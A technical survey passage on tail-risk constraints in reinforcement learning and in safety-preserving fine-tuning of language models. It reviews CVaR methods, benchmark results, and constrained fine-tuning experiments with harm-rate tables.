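The most common way to choose a radius is from the sample size. With few data, $\hat P$ is a poor estimate of the distribution the data came from, and the radius should make up for the error. For a chi-square ball the worst-case mean is $\hat\mu + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\hat\sigma$. A standard one-sided confidence bound for the mean, with an error probability of 5%, is $\hat\mu + 1.645\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. The two agree if

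$$\varepsilon = \frac{1.645^2}{N} = \frac{2.7}{N}.$$

With 1,000 samples, the radius is 0.0027, and a 5% tolerance becomes a nominal tolerance of 4.0%. With a million samples, the nominal tolerance is almost 5%. Kuhn and colleagues cite results showing that such a $1/N$ radius gives the least conservative confidence bound in large samples, for the reversed Kullback–Leibler ball and a broader class of divergences.

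The radius here guarantees the bound on the mean. If costs vary continuously, a chi-square or Kullback–Leibler ball around a finite sample never contains the true distribution, because it contains only reweightings of that sample. A Wasserstein ball can contain the true distribution, but in $m$ dimensions (with $m$ above 2) the distance between that distribution and a sample of size $N$ typically shrinks only like $N^{-1/m}$. In 20 dimensions, halving the radius takes about a million times as much data.

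A radius chosen this way accounts only for how well the sample represents its source, not for how deployment may differ from that source. The radius goes to zero as the sample grows, so a developer with a very large dataset would have almost no protection against distribution shift, even though its model may face as much shift as any other.

Cross-validation in its usual form has the same weakness. The team trains a policy at each of several radii, measures its failure rate on held-back data, and keeps the smallest radius that meets the tolerance. If the team picks the held-back data at random, they come from the same distribution as the rest, so this corrects for overfitting but not for shift. Holding back a whole language, a whole customer or the most recent month is more informative, because the chosen radius then reflects at least one real change. The team can no longer use the data that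 determined the radius as an independent test of the final policy.

The third option is to measure a shift that has already happened. Suppose the assistant's traffic moves from 90% everyday, 8% medical and 2% security requests to 80%, 14% and 6%. The total variation between the two mixes is 0.10, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.050 and the chi-square divergence is 0.136. If the failure rates within the groups stay the same, the overall rate rises from 0.74% to 1.64%. A ball with exactly the right radius can still predict something much worse:

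| Ambiguity set sized to the observed shift | Worst-case failure rate |
|---|---|
| Total variation over complete outcomes, 0.10 | 10.7% |
| Kullback–Leibler over complete outcomes, 0.050 | 4.8% |
| Chi-square over complete outcomes, 0.136 | 3.9% |
| Total variation over the group shares only, 0.10 | 2.7% |

Every set in the table contains the observed shift, but the one that uses the group structure includes by far the fewest unnecessary distributions. A team that can describe the shifts it expects should probably build the set from that description before trying a general-purpose ball.

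Almost every prompt is unique, so two logs of raw prompts have a total variation close to 1 and an infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence even if the distribution of prompts hasn't changed. Sorting prompts into categories makes these distances meaningful, but it hides any shift within a category, so the measured divergence is at most the true one. Past shifts may also be a poor guide to future ones when attackers are involved, because attackers choose their prompts after seeing how the new policy behaves.

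A team with no record of past shifts can instead calculate how large a shift the policy would tolerate. In the example, if the other two groups keep their relative sizes, the overall failure rate passes 1% once security requests rise from 2% to more than 3.3% of traffic. The people who run the service can judge whether that rise is likely, whereas they would struggle to judge whether a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.1 is realistic.

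## Training agents under limits on worst-episode cost

Whichever distributions a constraint covers, training still has to find a policy that meets it. Most experience with tail constraints comes from reinforcement learning, largely with simulated robots. An agent acts for many steps, and the cost of the episode is the total $Z = \sum_t c_t$. The usual goal is to maximize the expected total reward $R$ while the worst $\alpha$ share of episodes stays, on average, within a budget $b$:

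$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) \le b.$$

### One round of training

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, put Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula inside a Lagrangian. The trial cutoff $t$ then becomes one more number to train:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\Big(t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-t)_+\big] - b\Big).$$

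Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for $N$ episodes. For episode $i$, record the reward $R_i$, the cost $Z_i$ and the direction $g_i$ in which a small change to the weights would make that episode's actions more likely.
2. Raise the cutoff $t$ if more than an $\alpha$ share of the episodes exceed it, and lower it if fewer do.
3. Move the weights along $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i\big(R_i - \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}(Z_i - t)_+\big)$.
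4. Raise $\lambda$ if the estimated CVaR is above $b$, and otherwise lower it, though never below zero.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and a cutoff of 60, an episode with a cost of 100 has its reward reduced by $(\lambda/\alpha)(100 - 60) = 5 \times 40 = 200$, so training makes its actions less likely. An episode with a cost of 59 receives no penalty. For a chance constraint, the penalty uses an indicator of failure instead of the excess over the cutoff.

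Chow and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a locally optimal policy if the cutoff adjusts fastest and the multiplier slowest. That policy may still be far from the best one. They tested the procedure on an optimal stopping problem and on choosing advertisements, both much simpler than controlling a robot.

### What a multiplier can find

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that, for an ordinary limit on average cost, the highest attainable value of the Lagrangian with the best multiplier equals the highest reward attainable within the budget. This is surprising because the problem is not convex in the policy.

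Their proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in this measure. The attainable measures form a convex set, since for any two policies some third policy has the average of their measures. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, so the duality gap is zero. The proof needs bounded rewards and a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). A small gap remains for neural networks. If a network can match any policy to within $\epsilon$, its occupation measure is off by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\epsilon$ at a discount factor of 0.99. The gap can be larger when the dynamics are uncertain, as *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong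 Duality* (2025) shows.

The right multiplier may not single out the right policy, even though it seems at first to make constrained learning no harder than ordinary learning, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) remarks. Suppose one policy has a reward of 10 and a cost of 50, another has 0 for both, and the budget is 25. The best plan is to use each half the time, for an average reward of 5. At $\lambda = 0.2$ both policies score zero. Below that value the first policy scores higher, and above it the second does, so training can swing between them as the multiplier adjusts.

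The proof fails under a CVaR constraint because mixing two permitted policies can give a forbidden one. Suppose policy A always costs 20, and policy B costs 50 in 5% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Their CVaRs at $\alpha = 0.1$ are 20 and 25, so both meet a budget of 25. An agent that picks between them by coin toss before each episode has a CVaR of 27.5, because the worst tenth of its episodes is made up of B's episodes that cost 50 and A's episodes that cost 20.

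### Adding the cost so far to the state

Most current methods also train a critic, a network that predicts future reward or cost from a given state and action, so that the policy can learn from single steps instead of whole episodes. This works for a plain total because the agent's next action can't change the cost already incurred.

The amount a step adds to the excess $(Z-t)_+$ depends on the cost already incurred. Suppose the cutoff $t$ is 60, a shortcut adds 20 to the cost, and the rest of the route adds nothing. If the agent has already incurred 10, the shortcut adds nothing to the excess. If it has incurred 55, the shortcut adds 15. The agent may have the same location and view in both cases, so a policy based only on the agent's surroundings has to treat them alike.

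Chow and colleagues therefore add the accumulated cost to the state. Tangri and Calliess do the same to estimate a variance, which requires the average of $Z^2$. If the cost so far is $y$ and the next step costs $c$, the squared total grows by

$$(y+c)^2 - y^2 = c^2 + 2yc.$$

A step that costs 1 adds 1 to the squared total cost at the start of an episode, but 41 once the agent has accumulated a cost of 20. With the accumulated cost $y$ in the state, the critic can learn these increments like any other cost. The excess over a fixed cutoff $t$ also becomes a sum of per-step terms, so for each $t$ the problem is again an ordinary CMDP and the zero-gap result applies.

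Sauté RL, a 2022 method, adds the remaining share of the cost budget to the agent's state and replaces the reward with a penalty whenever that share is negative. It tries to keep every episode within the budget, which is stricter than limiting CVaR.

Many later methods omit the accumulated cost and limit the CVaR of the future cost from each state. Tetteh and Fleming warn that this is not interchangeable with the CVaR of whole-episode cost. Suppose one starting layout in ten always leads to a cost of 100 and the others always lead to zero. A perfect critic would predict a CVaR of 100 in the bad layouts and 0 in the rest, which averages 10 over starting states, even though the worst tenth of episodes have a cost of 100.

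### Estimating the tail

The simplest estimate is the average cost of the most costly recent episodes. It requires no assumptions about the cost distribution, but it uses few episodes and doesn't identify which step went wrong.

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), from 2021, fits a normal distribution instead. It extends soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience and encourages varied actions. The cost critic predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the future cost of each action, and the CVaR follows from a formula:

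$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \mu + \frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha}\,\sigma,$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$, and $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve. For the worst tenth, this is $\mu + 1.755\,\sigma$. WCSAC tunes the weight on this estimate during training, along with the weight on varied actions, as *GIN* (2022) describes.

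Assuming that costs follow a normal curve makes CVaR fast to compute. This matters because, as *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) explains, training needs a CVaR for every stored step at every update. The paper argues that the normal curve's thin tail is not very restrictive if losses are bounded. But bounded costs can still be far from normal. For a policy that costs 100 in a tenth of episodes and 0 in the rest, the normal formula gives a CVaR of 63 over the worst tenth of episodes, while the true value is 100. The error is worse for very small failure rates. On one of Tangri and Calliess's tasks, a normal curve with the measured mean and variance predicted about one failure in a billion episodes, and the actual rate was two million times higher.

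A quantile critic avoids the assumption by predicting a set of quantiles and averaging the highest ones. When it is trained to predict the 90% quantile, underestimating an outcome counts nine times as much as overestimating it by the same amount, which pushes the prediction up until about 10% of outcomes exceed it. In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) use quantiles for the task's ordinary costs but estimate safety violations separately. They smooth the observed violation costs into a curve and add the curve's CVaR to the training loss.

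Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) prove in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (SL-SAC) that a quantile critic's CVaR is off by at most $\delta/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\delta$ is here the root-mean-square error of its quantiles. If $\delta$ is 5, the error could reach about 16 for the worst tenth ($\alpha = 0.1$) and 50 for the worst hundredth ($\alpha = 0.01$).

WCSAC updates the multiplier $\lambda$ from the critic's estimate, so if the critic underestimates the tail, the penalty may also stay too low even when episodes incur high costs. SL-SAC uses the critic to compare actions but sets the multiplier from the CVaR of recent completed episodes. It also adds noise to the training of its reward critics to keep them from settling on poor solutions. It had the lowest average cost on seven of ten tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. Keswani and colleagues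 report only average costs for these tasks, so their results don't show whether the method keeps the tail within budget.

### Too few failures to learn from

A batch of 1,000 episodes with a 2% failure rate contains about 20 failures, and the standard error of the measured rate is about 22% of the rate. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the batch contains about one failure, and the standard error is as large as the rate. The relative error in the estimated policy gradient also grows as failures become rarer.

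Tangri and Calliess compare the relative variance of three estimators (the variance divided by the square of the quantity estimated) for a batch of $N$ episodes. It scales as $1/(pN)$ for a failure count, where $p$ is the failure rate, and as $1/(\alpha N)$ for CVaR. For Cantelli's bound, which uses only the mean and variance of the cost, it scales as $1/(fN)$, where $f$ is the share of episodes with any cost. If half of all episodes have some cost, the Cantelli estimate stays equally stable as the tolerance shrinks.

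This advantage disappears if harmless episodes have exactly zero cost, because $f$ is then as small as the failure rate. The result also assumes that rare outcomes do not dominate the mean and variance. If one episode in 10,000 has a cost of a million and the rest have costs of a few units, most batches will contain no such episode, and variance estimates from those batches will be far too low.

Their method, Canary, limits how far each update can change the policy. If no permitted update satisfies the constraint, it first brings the average cost within the limit and then reduces the violation of Cantelli's bound. They trained each method 30 times per task, with a different random seed each time. The table compares Canary with CVaR-CPO, which limits CVaR with a quantile critic. The tolerated failure rate was 2%, and a run counts as safe if its average failure rate over the second half of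 training was no higher than that.

| Task and method | Failure rate | Safe runs | Reward | Reward with no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt, Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 | 1,321 |
| EcoAnt, CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 | 1,321 |
| PointGoal, Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 | 69 |
| PointGoal, CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 | 69 |
| IcyLake, Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| IcyLake, CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 | 1.00 |

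Canary was at least as reliable on every task but earned less reward. At a tolerance of 2%, Cantelli's inequality requires the mean to be $\sqrt{49} = 7$ standard deviations below the threshold. The median margins were 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, and every run on those two tasks violated the Cantelli constraint at the end of training, so Canary's reliability does not come from the inequality's guarantee. The failure rates were low because the bound is so conservative that most policies stayed within the 2% tolerance even when they narrowly missed the required margin.

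### When caution prevents learning

A cautious agent may never discover the safe solution. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a small maze with two routes to the goal and a cost budget of 5. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, which has a 10% chance of happening. The long route always costs 4. The short route costs 3.8 on average, so it satisfies a limit on the mean, but the worst 5% of its episodes cost 20, so only the long route satisfies the tail constraint.

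WCSAC found the long route in three of ten runs. In the others it took neither route, which McCarthy and colleagues attribute to overestimating the cost of the long one. Their method, ORAC, trains several critics and explores using optimistic estimates, high for reward and low for cost. This encourages the agent to explore where the critics disagree, while the policy itself still trains on cautious estimates. ORAC found the long route in eight of ten runs. When the guard was present 15% of the time, ORAC found it in all ten runs, compared with six for WCSAC. Because the agent explores optimistically while it is learning, the method is better suited to training in a simulator than on a physical robot near people.

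*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) uses disagreement the opposite way, as a penalty. Five cost critics train on different random selections of the data, and the policy avoids actions on which they disagree. In a test that removed part of the training data, disagreement rose in the missing region. But disagreement measures the critics' uncertainty, which can be low even when an action is dangerous. After thousands of trips past a guard who appears 10% of the time, all five critics would agree on the average cost, and the penalty would vanish.

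The penalty also acts only through the multiplier on average cost, so it has no effect when that multiplier is zero. On one task, the multiplier was positive in only 0.1% of logged updates. Hou and colleagues state that the penalty is not an independent tail constraint. They compared seven methods on five tasks, with five seeds each. Of the 175 final policies, 18 met the budget on average but exceeded it in the worst 5% of episodes. They tested each policy on 20 episodes, so the worst 5% was a single episode.

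### A study in which most constraints failed

Tetteh and Fleming studied when tail constraints work, using Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. In the navigation tasks, a robot incurs a cost for each step on which it enters a hazard or commits another violation. In the locomotion tasks, it incurs a cost for each step above a speed limit. A policy counted as tail-safe if the average cost of its ten worst episodes out of 100 was at most 25. Most results cover three seeds.

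They first tested five standard algorithms that limit only average cost. On PointGoal1, where a robot drives to a series of goals among fixed hazards, the results were:

| Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | Worst-decile cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

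On two harder navigation tasks, the worst-decile costs were between 246 and 455. Over all three tasks, they were 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget of 25. But only one of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, CPO on PointGoal1, kept even its average cost within that budget. The other eight failed to limit average cost, the easier problem the algorithms were designed for, so they are weak evidence that limiting the average still leaves high costs in the worst episodes.

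Tetteh and Fleming then tightened the constraints in 38 single-seed runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, a task with buttons to press and moving obstacles. They tried four families of methods:

- Thirteen runs learned to predict which states allow a safe continuation, and most used the predictions to decide when to pursue reward.
- Four added the remaining budget to the state, as Sauté RL does.
- Twelve set the multiplier from the last ten episodes, using either their CVaR, which for the worst tenth is the single most expensive episode, or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
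- Nine used a quantile critic for each state and action.

In all four families, reward fell to nearly zero as the penalty on cost grew, while the worst-decile cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. None of the policies tested after training was tail-safe.

The paper's own controller, OQ-SAC, adapts ORAC and uses a fixed multiplier for each task. It was tail-safe on every seed for three of the four locomotion tasks and on four of five seeds for the fourth, but it was never tail-safe on the four navigation tasks. The tail estimate did not explain the better locomotion results. A version of OQ-SAC that penalized only average cost was also safe on every seed of the two locomotion tasks where it was tested. On one of those tasks, its average reward was 1,246, compared with 877 for the full method.

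Ordinary SAC-Lagrangian also produced tail-safe policies on those two tasks, in single runs, when its target for average cost was lowered from 25 to 10 or 5. Both targets are looser than the 2.5 that would guarantee a safe tail. Lowering the target takes almost no extra work, so a team should probably try it before building a tail critic.

### Their explanation and its limits

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail of the cost distribution can be controlled only where a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in reward. In tests of 200 episodes, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in 100% of episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d, with high rewards. On the navigation task PointGoal2, safe episodes had almost no reward. On PointButton1, only 7% of test episodes were both safe and high in reward.

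Part of this is arithmetic. If ten or more of 100 episodes exceed the budget of 25, the ten worst all cost more than 25, and so does their average. Every tail-safe policy must therefore keep more than 90% of its episodes within the budget. The explanation also describes policies after training, so a team cannot use it to determine beforehand whether a task has a good safe policy.

Their own experiment with different numbers of hazards complicates it further. With one hazard on PointGoal1, 90% of episodes were within the budget and had an average reward of 28, but the worst-decile cost was 40.9. With two hazards, 94% were within the budget, but reward was slightly negative and the worst-decile cost was 116. They used only one seed. They also used the same multiplier for every setting, so a larger one might have made the one-hazard policy safe.

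For each locomotion task, at least one method succeeded, but no method succeeded on any navigation task. Any difference between the two groups of tasks could therefore explain the result. In locomotion, the robot can avoid all cost by moving more slowly, whereas navigation requires it to find a path through a new layout each time.

The estimates are also noisy. If a policy costs 200 in 5% of episodes and nothing otherwise, its true worst-decile cost is 100, but an estimate from 100 test episodes will fall below 60 or above 140 about a quarter of the time. Noise of this size could explain the one failed Walker2d run, which scored 28.3, but it cannot explain costs many times the budget across multiple tasks.

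### A poor optimizer or an impossible task

When a constraint fails, the optimizer may have missed a good safe policy, or none may exist. The PointGoal1 failures seem to be at least partly the first kind. Hazards there do not move, so a robot that starts outside them and stands still incurs no cost. The tightened policies earned about as little reward as that robot would, yet their worst episodes still had costs above 130, so training had failed to find even the safe policy of standing still.

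McCarthy and colleagues also did far better on a modified PointGoal1. SAC-Lagrangian earned a reward of 35.1, with an average cost of 31 in its worst quarter of episodes. ORAC earned 32.8 and reduced that tail cost to 10, exactly the budget. WCSAC came close to ORAC, with a reward of 32.1 and a tail cost of 10.6. Because ORAC's worst quarter of episodes averaged 10, its worst tenth can have averaged at most 25, or 2.5 times the budget, while the lowest figure in Tetteh and Fleming's table is 4.4 times. The comparison is loose because McCarthy and colleagues used shorter episodes with longer simulated steps and trained for five million steps instead of one million, but it suggests that a policy close to both goals exists on a similar task.

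A team can run the same kinds of check, starting by training on cost alone. If the resulting policy does worse than standing still or following a simple script, the optimizer or the cost estimate is at fault. The team can then repeat the full training with several seeds and a range of fixed multipliers. The task is the same in every run, so a single run that produces a policy both safe and useful on fresh episodes proves that such a policy exists. WCSAC's three successes in ten runs of the maze are evidence of this kind. If every run fails, longer training, more exploration or starting from a policy trained with fewer hazards may still succeed.

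Failed runs can't prove that a task is impossible, but a simulator can sometimes give stronger evidence. For each starting layout, the team can use full knowledge of the layout to search for a successful run within the budget. If at least a tenth of layouts have no such run, every tail-safe policy must leave the task unfinished in some of them, and the team has to change the task, the budget or the robot. If almost every layout has one, the task may still be too hard for a robot that sees only its surroundings. Retraining the robot with better sensors in simulation would show whether limited information is the obstacle.

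## Fine-tuning language models under limits on harmful responses

A language model can always satisfy a limit on harm by refusing every request, just as a robot can by standing still, but refusing seems easier to learn. Keeping the model useful is therefore harder than finding a safe policy. Most methods also simplify the optimization by treating a whole response as a single action with a single cost, so they don't have to track accumulated cost.

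### Protecting safe responses during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on new data can undo its earlier safety training, even if the new data are harmless. Entesari and Fazlyab limit this damage with a chance constraint. Their cost compares the model before fine-tuning, $\pi_0$, with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, on prompts $x_i$ that each come with a recorded safe response $y_i$:

$$\Delta_i = \ln \pi_0(y_i \mid x_i) - \ln \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

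This degradation is positive if the safe response has become less likely. At 0.1 its probability has fallen by about 10%, and at 5 the response is about 150 times less likely than before. Training minimizes the loss on the new task, subject to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i > \tau\} \le \alpha.$$

At most a share $\alpha$ of the $n$ safety examples may therefore degrade by more than $\tau$. To get a useful gradient, Entesari and Fazlyab replace the indicator with a hinge:

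$$g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 + \beta(\Delta_i - \tau)\big)_+ - \alpha \le 0.$$

An ordinary training step moves the weights along $-\nabla L$, the direction that lowers the task loss $L$ fastest. If that step would raise $g$ too quickly, the method takes the closest direction that does not:

$$d = -\nabla L - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \left(\frac{k\,g - \nabla g \cdot \nabla L}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right)_+.$$

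Suppose a model has only two weights, the task direction $-\nabla L$ is $(2, 1)$, the gradient $\nabla g$ is $(1, 0)$, and the model is at the limit, so $g = 0$. Then $\lambda = 2$ and the corrected direction is $(0, 1)$. The correction removes the part of the step that would raise $g$ and leaves the rest unchanged.

If the model is over the limit, the term $k\,g$ pushes it back toward the limit. Entesari and Fazlyab set $k$ to the inverse of the learning rate, so one corrected step should return $g$ to about zero. Their optimizer, AdamW, rescales the step for each weight, so this arithmetic is only approximate.

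The number $\lambda$ acts as a Lagrange multiplier, but the method recomputes it at every step instead of building it up from past violations. This requires a second pass through the model and about doubles the time per step. Entesari and Fazlyab also tried a moving multiplier, which avoids the extra pass. With it, their smallest model gave more harmful responses after training on mathematics (38.0% against 30.3%), but about as many after training on film reviews.

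### Results with half of the training data harmful

The tests covered three open models, Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose names end with their size in billions of parameters. Entesari and Fazlyab first trained each model on 5,000 safe responses from BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and responses with safety labels. They then fine-tuned it on 500 harmful responses and 500 examples from an ordinary task. The ordinary task was either classifying film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2), sorting news stories by topic (AG News) or solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

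To measure harm, they gave each model 700 new harmful prompts and counted the responses that a moderation model scored above 0.4. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Model and task | Harm before fine-tuning | Harm, no defence | Harm, constrained | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, reviews | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Qwen 4B, mathematics | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
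| Qwen 9B, reviews | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| Qwen 9B, mathematics | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama 8B, reviews | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

On film reviews, the constraint kept harm at its earlier level and lowered accuracy by at most about two points. Harm levels were similar on news stories. For the 4B model on reviews, raising the share of harmful training data from 5% to 50% increased harm from 31% to 34% with the constraint, and from 43% to 55% without a defence. This makes the constraint useful for anyone who has to fine-tune on data they cannot fully check.

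On mathematics, the constrained 4B model solved only 26.7% of the problems, with a standard deviation of 11 points across seeds. The original model solved 28% before either stage of training, so the constraint prevented nearly all of the learning that the task was meant to produce. Two rival defences, SafeLoRA and AsFT, keep weight changes close to directions that they treat as safe. They held harm at about the same level, but the models using them solved only about 14% of the problems.

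The results for the 9B model support the method least. SafeLoRA led to slightly less harm than the constraint on all three tasks. The 90th percentile of the moderation score, a more direct measure of the tail, rose from 0.78 before fine-tuning to between 0.82 and 0.86 with the constraint, but stayed between 0.76 and 0.78 with SafeLoRA. The constrained scores varied by 0.03 to 0.06 across seeds, so the rise may be partly noise, but a method designed to control the tail should do better.

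A limit on degradation also preserves the faults of the reference model. The initial safety training reduced harm in the 4B model from 43.0% to 35.0%, but raised it from 43.4% to 54.6% in the 9B model and from 55.3% to 78.6% in Llama. Entesari and Fazlyab treat these retrained models as the relevant reference. For the 9B model and Llama, the constraint therefore preserved a level of harm well above that of the originally downloaded model.

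### What the tolerance controls

Entesari and Fazlyab used a threshold of $\tau = 0.1$, a slope of $\beta = 10$ and a tolerance of $\alpha = 0.05$. Read as a chance constraint, this lets 5% of the safety examples degrade by any amount. But as the comparison of surrogates showed, the hinge with these numbers limits the average positive degradation to 0.005, with improvements counted as zero. Entesari and Fazlyab do not mention this, but their results should be read as coming from a very strict limit on an average. With 5,000 safety examples, the chance constraint would allow 250 of them to degrade by 5, while the hinge constraint would allow only five to do so, and only if no other example degraded at all.

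Every example that has degraded gets the same weight in $\nabla g$, whether it degraded by 0.001 or by 5, so the update doesn't concentrate on the worst examples either. Under this constraint, improvements on easy examples cannot offset losses on others, as they could under a plain limit on average degradation. This may well explain much of the constraint's success. Testing that would require putting a plain average limit into the same gradient correction, which none of the eight rival defences in the paper does.

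Entesari and Fazlyab also varied the three settings, using the 4B model and film reviews:

| Setting changed | What the constraint then requires | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Average positive degradation at most 0.005 | 32.0% |
| $\alpha = 0.01$ | Average positive degradation at most 0.001 | 31.3% |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | Average positive degradation at most 0.01 | 30.0% |
| $\alpha = 0.2$ | Average positive degradation at most 0.02 | 31.4% |
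| $\tau = 0.2$ | Average degradation beyond 0.1 at most 0.005 | 35.0% |
| $\tau = 0$ | Most safe responses must become about 10% more likely | 32.3% |
| $\beta = 1$ | Most safe responses must become more than twice as likely | 30.3% |

A twentyfold change in $\alpha$ changed harm by two points, less than the standard deviation of 3.2 points across seeds in the main experiment. The 90th percentile of the moderation score rose with $\alpha$, from 0.704 to 0.730, but that is also within the usual variation. Entesari and Fazlyab present this insensitivity as robustness, but it also means $\alpha$ does not work as a tolerance in these experiments. All four values require safe responses to stay almost exactly as likely as before, so there was little reason for the results to differ.

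Small batches would make a 5% tolerance hard to enforce in any case, because each step estimates the constraint from ten safety examples. If 5% of all examples exceeded the threshold, about 60% of batches would contain none of them, and in every other batch the measured share would be at least 10%. Averaging the positive degradation gives a less erratic estimate, but a batch in which nothing has degraded still produces no correction, regardless of the other 4,990 examples.

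To control the tail, a team could choose settings under which small changes don't count toward the hinge. With $\tau = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, only degradation above 1 counts. The team could then vary $\alpha$ and check whether the share of badly degraded examples follows it.

Even an exact limit on degradation would not guarantee a limit on harmful responses, because the constraint measures how likely the model is to repeat particular recorded answers. A model can keep those answers likely while responding badly to new prompts, and one experiment suggests that this happens. Antibody, another defence, has its own safety training stage, which reduced harm in the 4B model to 20.4%. When Entesari and Fazlyab applied their constraint to that safer model, harm after fine-tuning on reviews rose to 37.8%, compared with 34.0% from the ordinary starting point. They suggest that the likelihood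 of the recorded answers misses part of what the safer training had achieved, and that the threshold may have needed retuning. They propose scoring the model's own responses instead.

### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

Safe RLHF and its successors do score the model's own responses, using a learned cost model. In Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), Chittepu and colleagues apply the relaxed dominance constraint described earlier to these costs, with a weight $w(q)$ on the improvement at each quantile:

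$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)_+\,dq \ge \kappa.$$

Equal weights treat all quantiles alike, while the CVaR weighting counts only the worst tenth.

Reversals, the quantiles at which the new policy is worse, do not count against it. Suppose each policy gives five equally common kinds of response, with costs above zero marking the harmful ones:

| Responses | Reference cost | New cost | Counted improvement |
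|---|---|---|---|
| Least harmful fifth | −20 | −40 | 20 |
| Next fifth | −10 | −30 | 20 |
| Middle fifth | 0 | −20 | 20 |
| Next fifth | 10 | −10 | 20 |
| Most harmful fifth | 20 | 60 | 0 |

With equal weights the improvements average 16, so the new policy satisfies the constraint for $\kappa = 10$, the value that Chittepu and colleagues use. Its average cost falls from 0 to −8, and fewer of its responses are harmful, but the cost of the worst fifth triples. The policy would fail the constraint if only the worst fifth were weighted, but even then, smaller improvements within that fifth could offset a large increase at the very top.

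The guarantee that the risk falls by the full $\kappa$ excludes such cases, because it assumes that there are no reversals. If there are some, Chittepu and colleagues prove only that

$$\rho_w(Z_{\text{new}}) \le \rho_w(Z_{\text{ref}}) - \kappa + \int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{new}}(q) - Q_{\text{ref}}(q)\big)_+\,dq.$$

where $\rho_w$ is the spectral risk measure with the same weights. The last term adds up the reversals, and the risk still falls if it is smaller than $\kappa$. In the example the reversals average 8, so the guaranteed fall is only 2.

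The constraint is also looser than an ordinary limit on the same risk measure. It counts improvements without subtracting reversals, so any policy that lowers $\rho_w$ by $\kappa$ satisfies it. In the experiments, the reference policy had an average cost of about zero. Chittepu and colleagues compared RAD with a version of Safe RLHF that required an average cost of −10 or lower, so every policy that met the Safe RLHF limit also met the RAD constraint with equal weights. If RAD produces safer models, the cause must be the other weightings or the way it trains.

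### How the method gets its gradient

Chittepu and colleagues train on the constraint by treating it as an optimal transport problem, related to the Wasserstein distance. With equal weights, the integral is the minimum transport cost between the two cost distributions, where a pair contributes only if the new cost is lower than the reference cost. A small smoothing term makes this quantity differentiable, and the Sinkhorn algorithm computes it quickly by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix. This gives a sensitivity $s_i$ for each quantile $q_i$ of the new policy's costs. Ignoring the smoothing, $s_i$ is proportional to the weight on that quantile if the new policy has improved there, and zero if it has become worse.

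The remaining step connects quantiles to the network's weights. A quantile falls when responses with costs at or below it become more likely. The exact rate depends on the density of costs at that point, which is unknown, so the method leaves it out. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ then earns its usual reward plus a bonus,

$$\lambda \sum_i s_i\, \mathbf{1}\{c(x,y) \le q_i\},$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ adjusts during training.

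Without the density, the bonus depends on a response's rank among the sampled costs, not the size of its cost. Under the CVaR weighting, if a policy has improved throughout its worst tenth, a response below the 90th percentile receives the full bonus, one at the 95th receives half, and one at the 99th receives a tenth. The most harmful response receives almost nothing whether its cost is 20 or 200. In the five-part example with equal weights, responses with costs of 0 and 60 would both receive no bonus, so the bonus would not directly favor the milder one.

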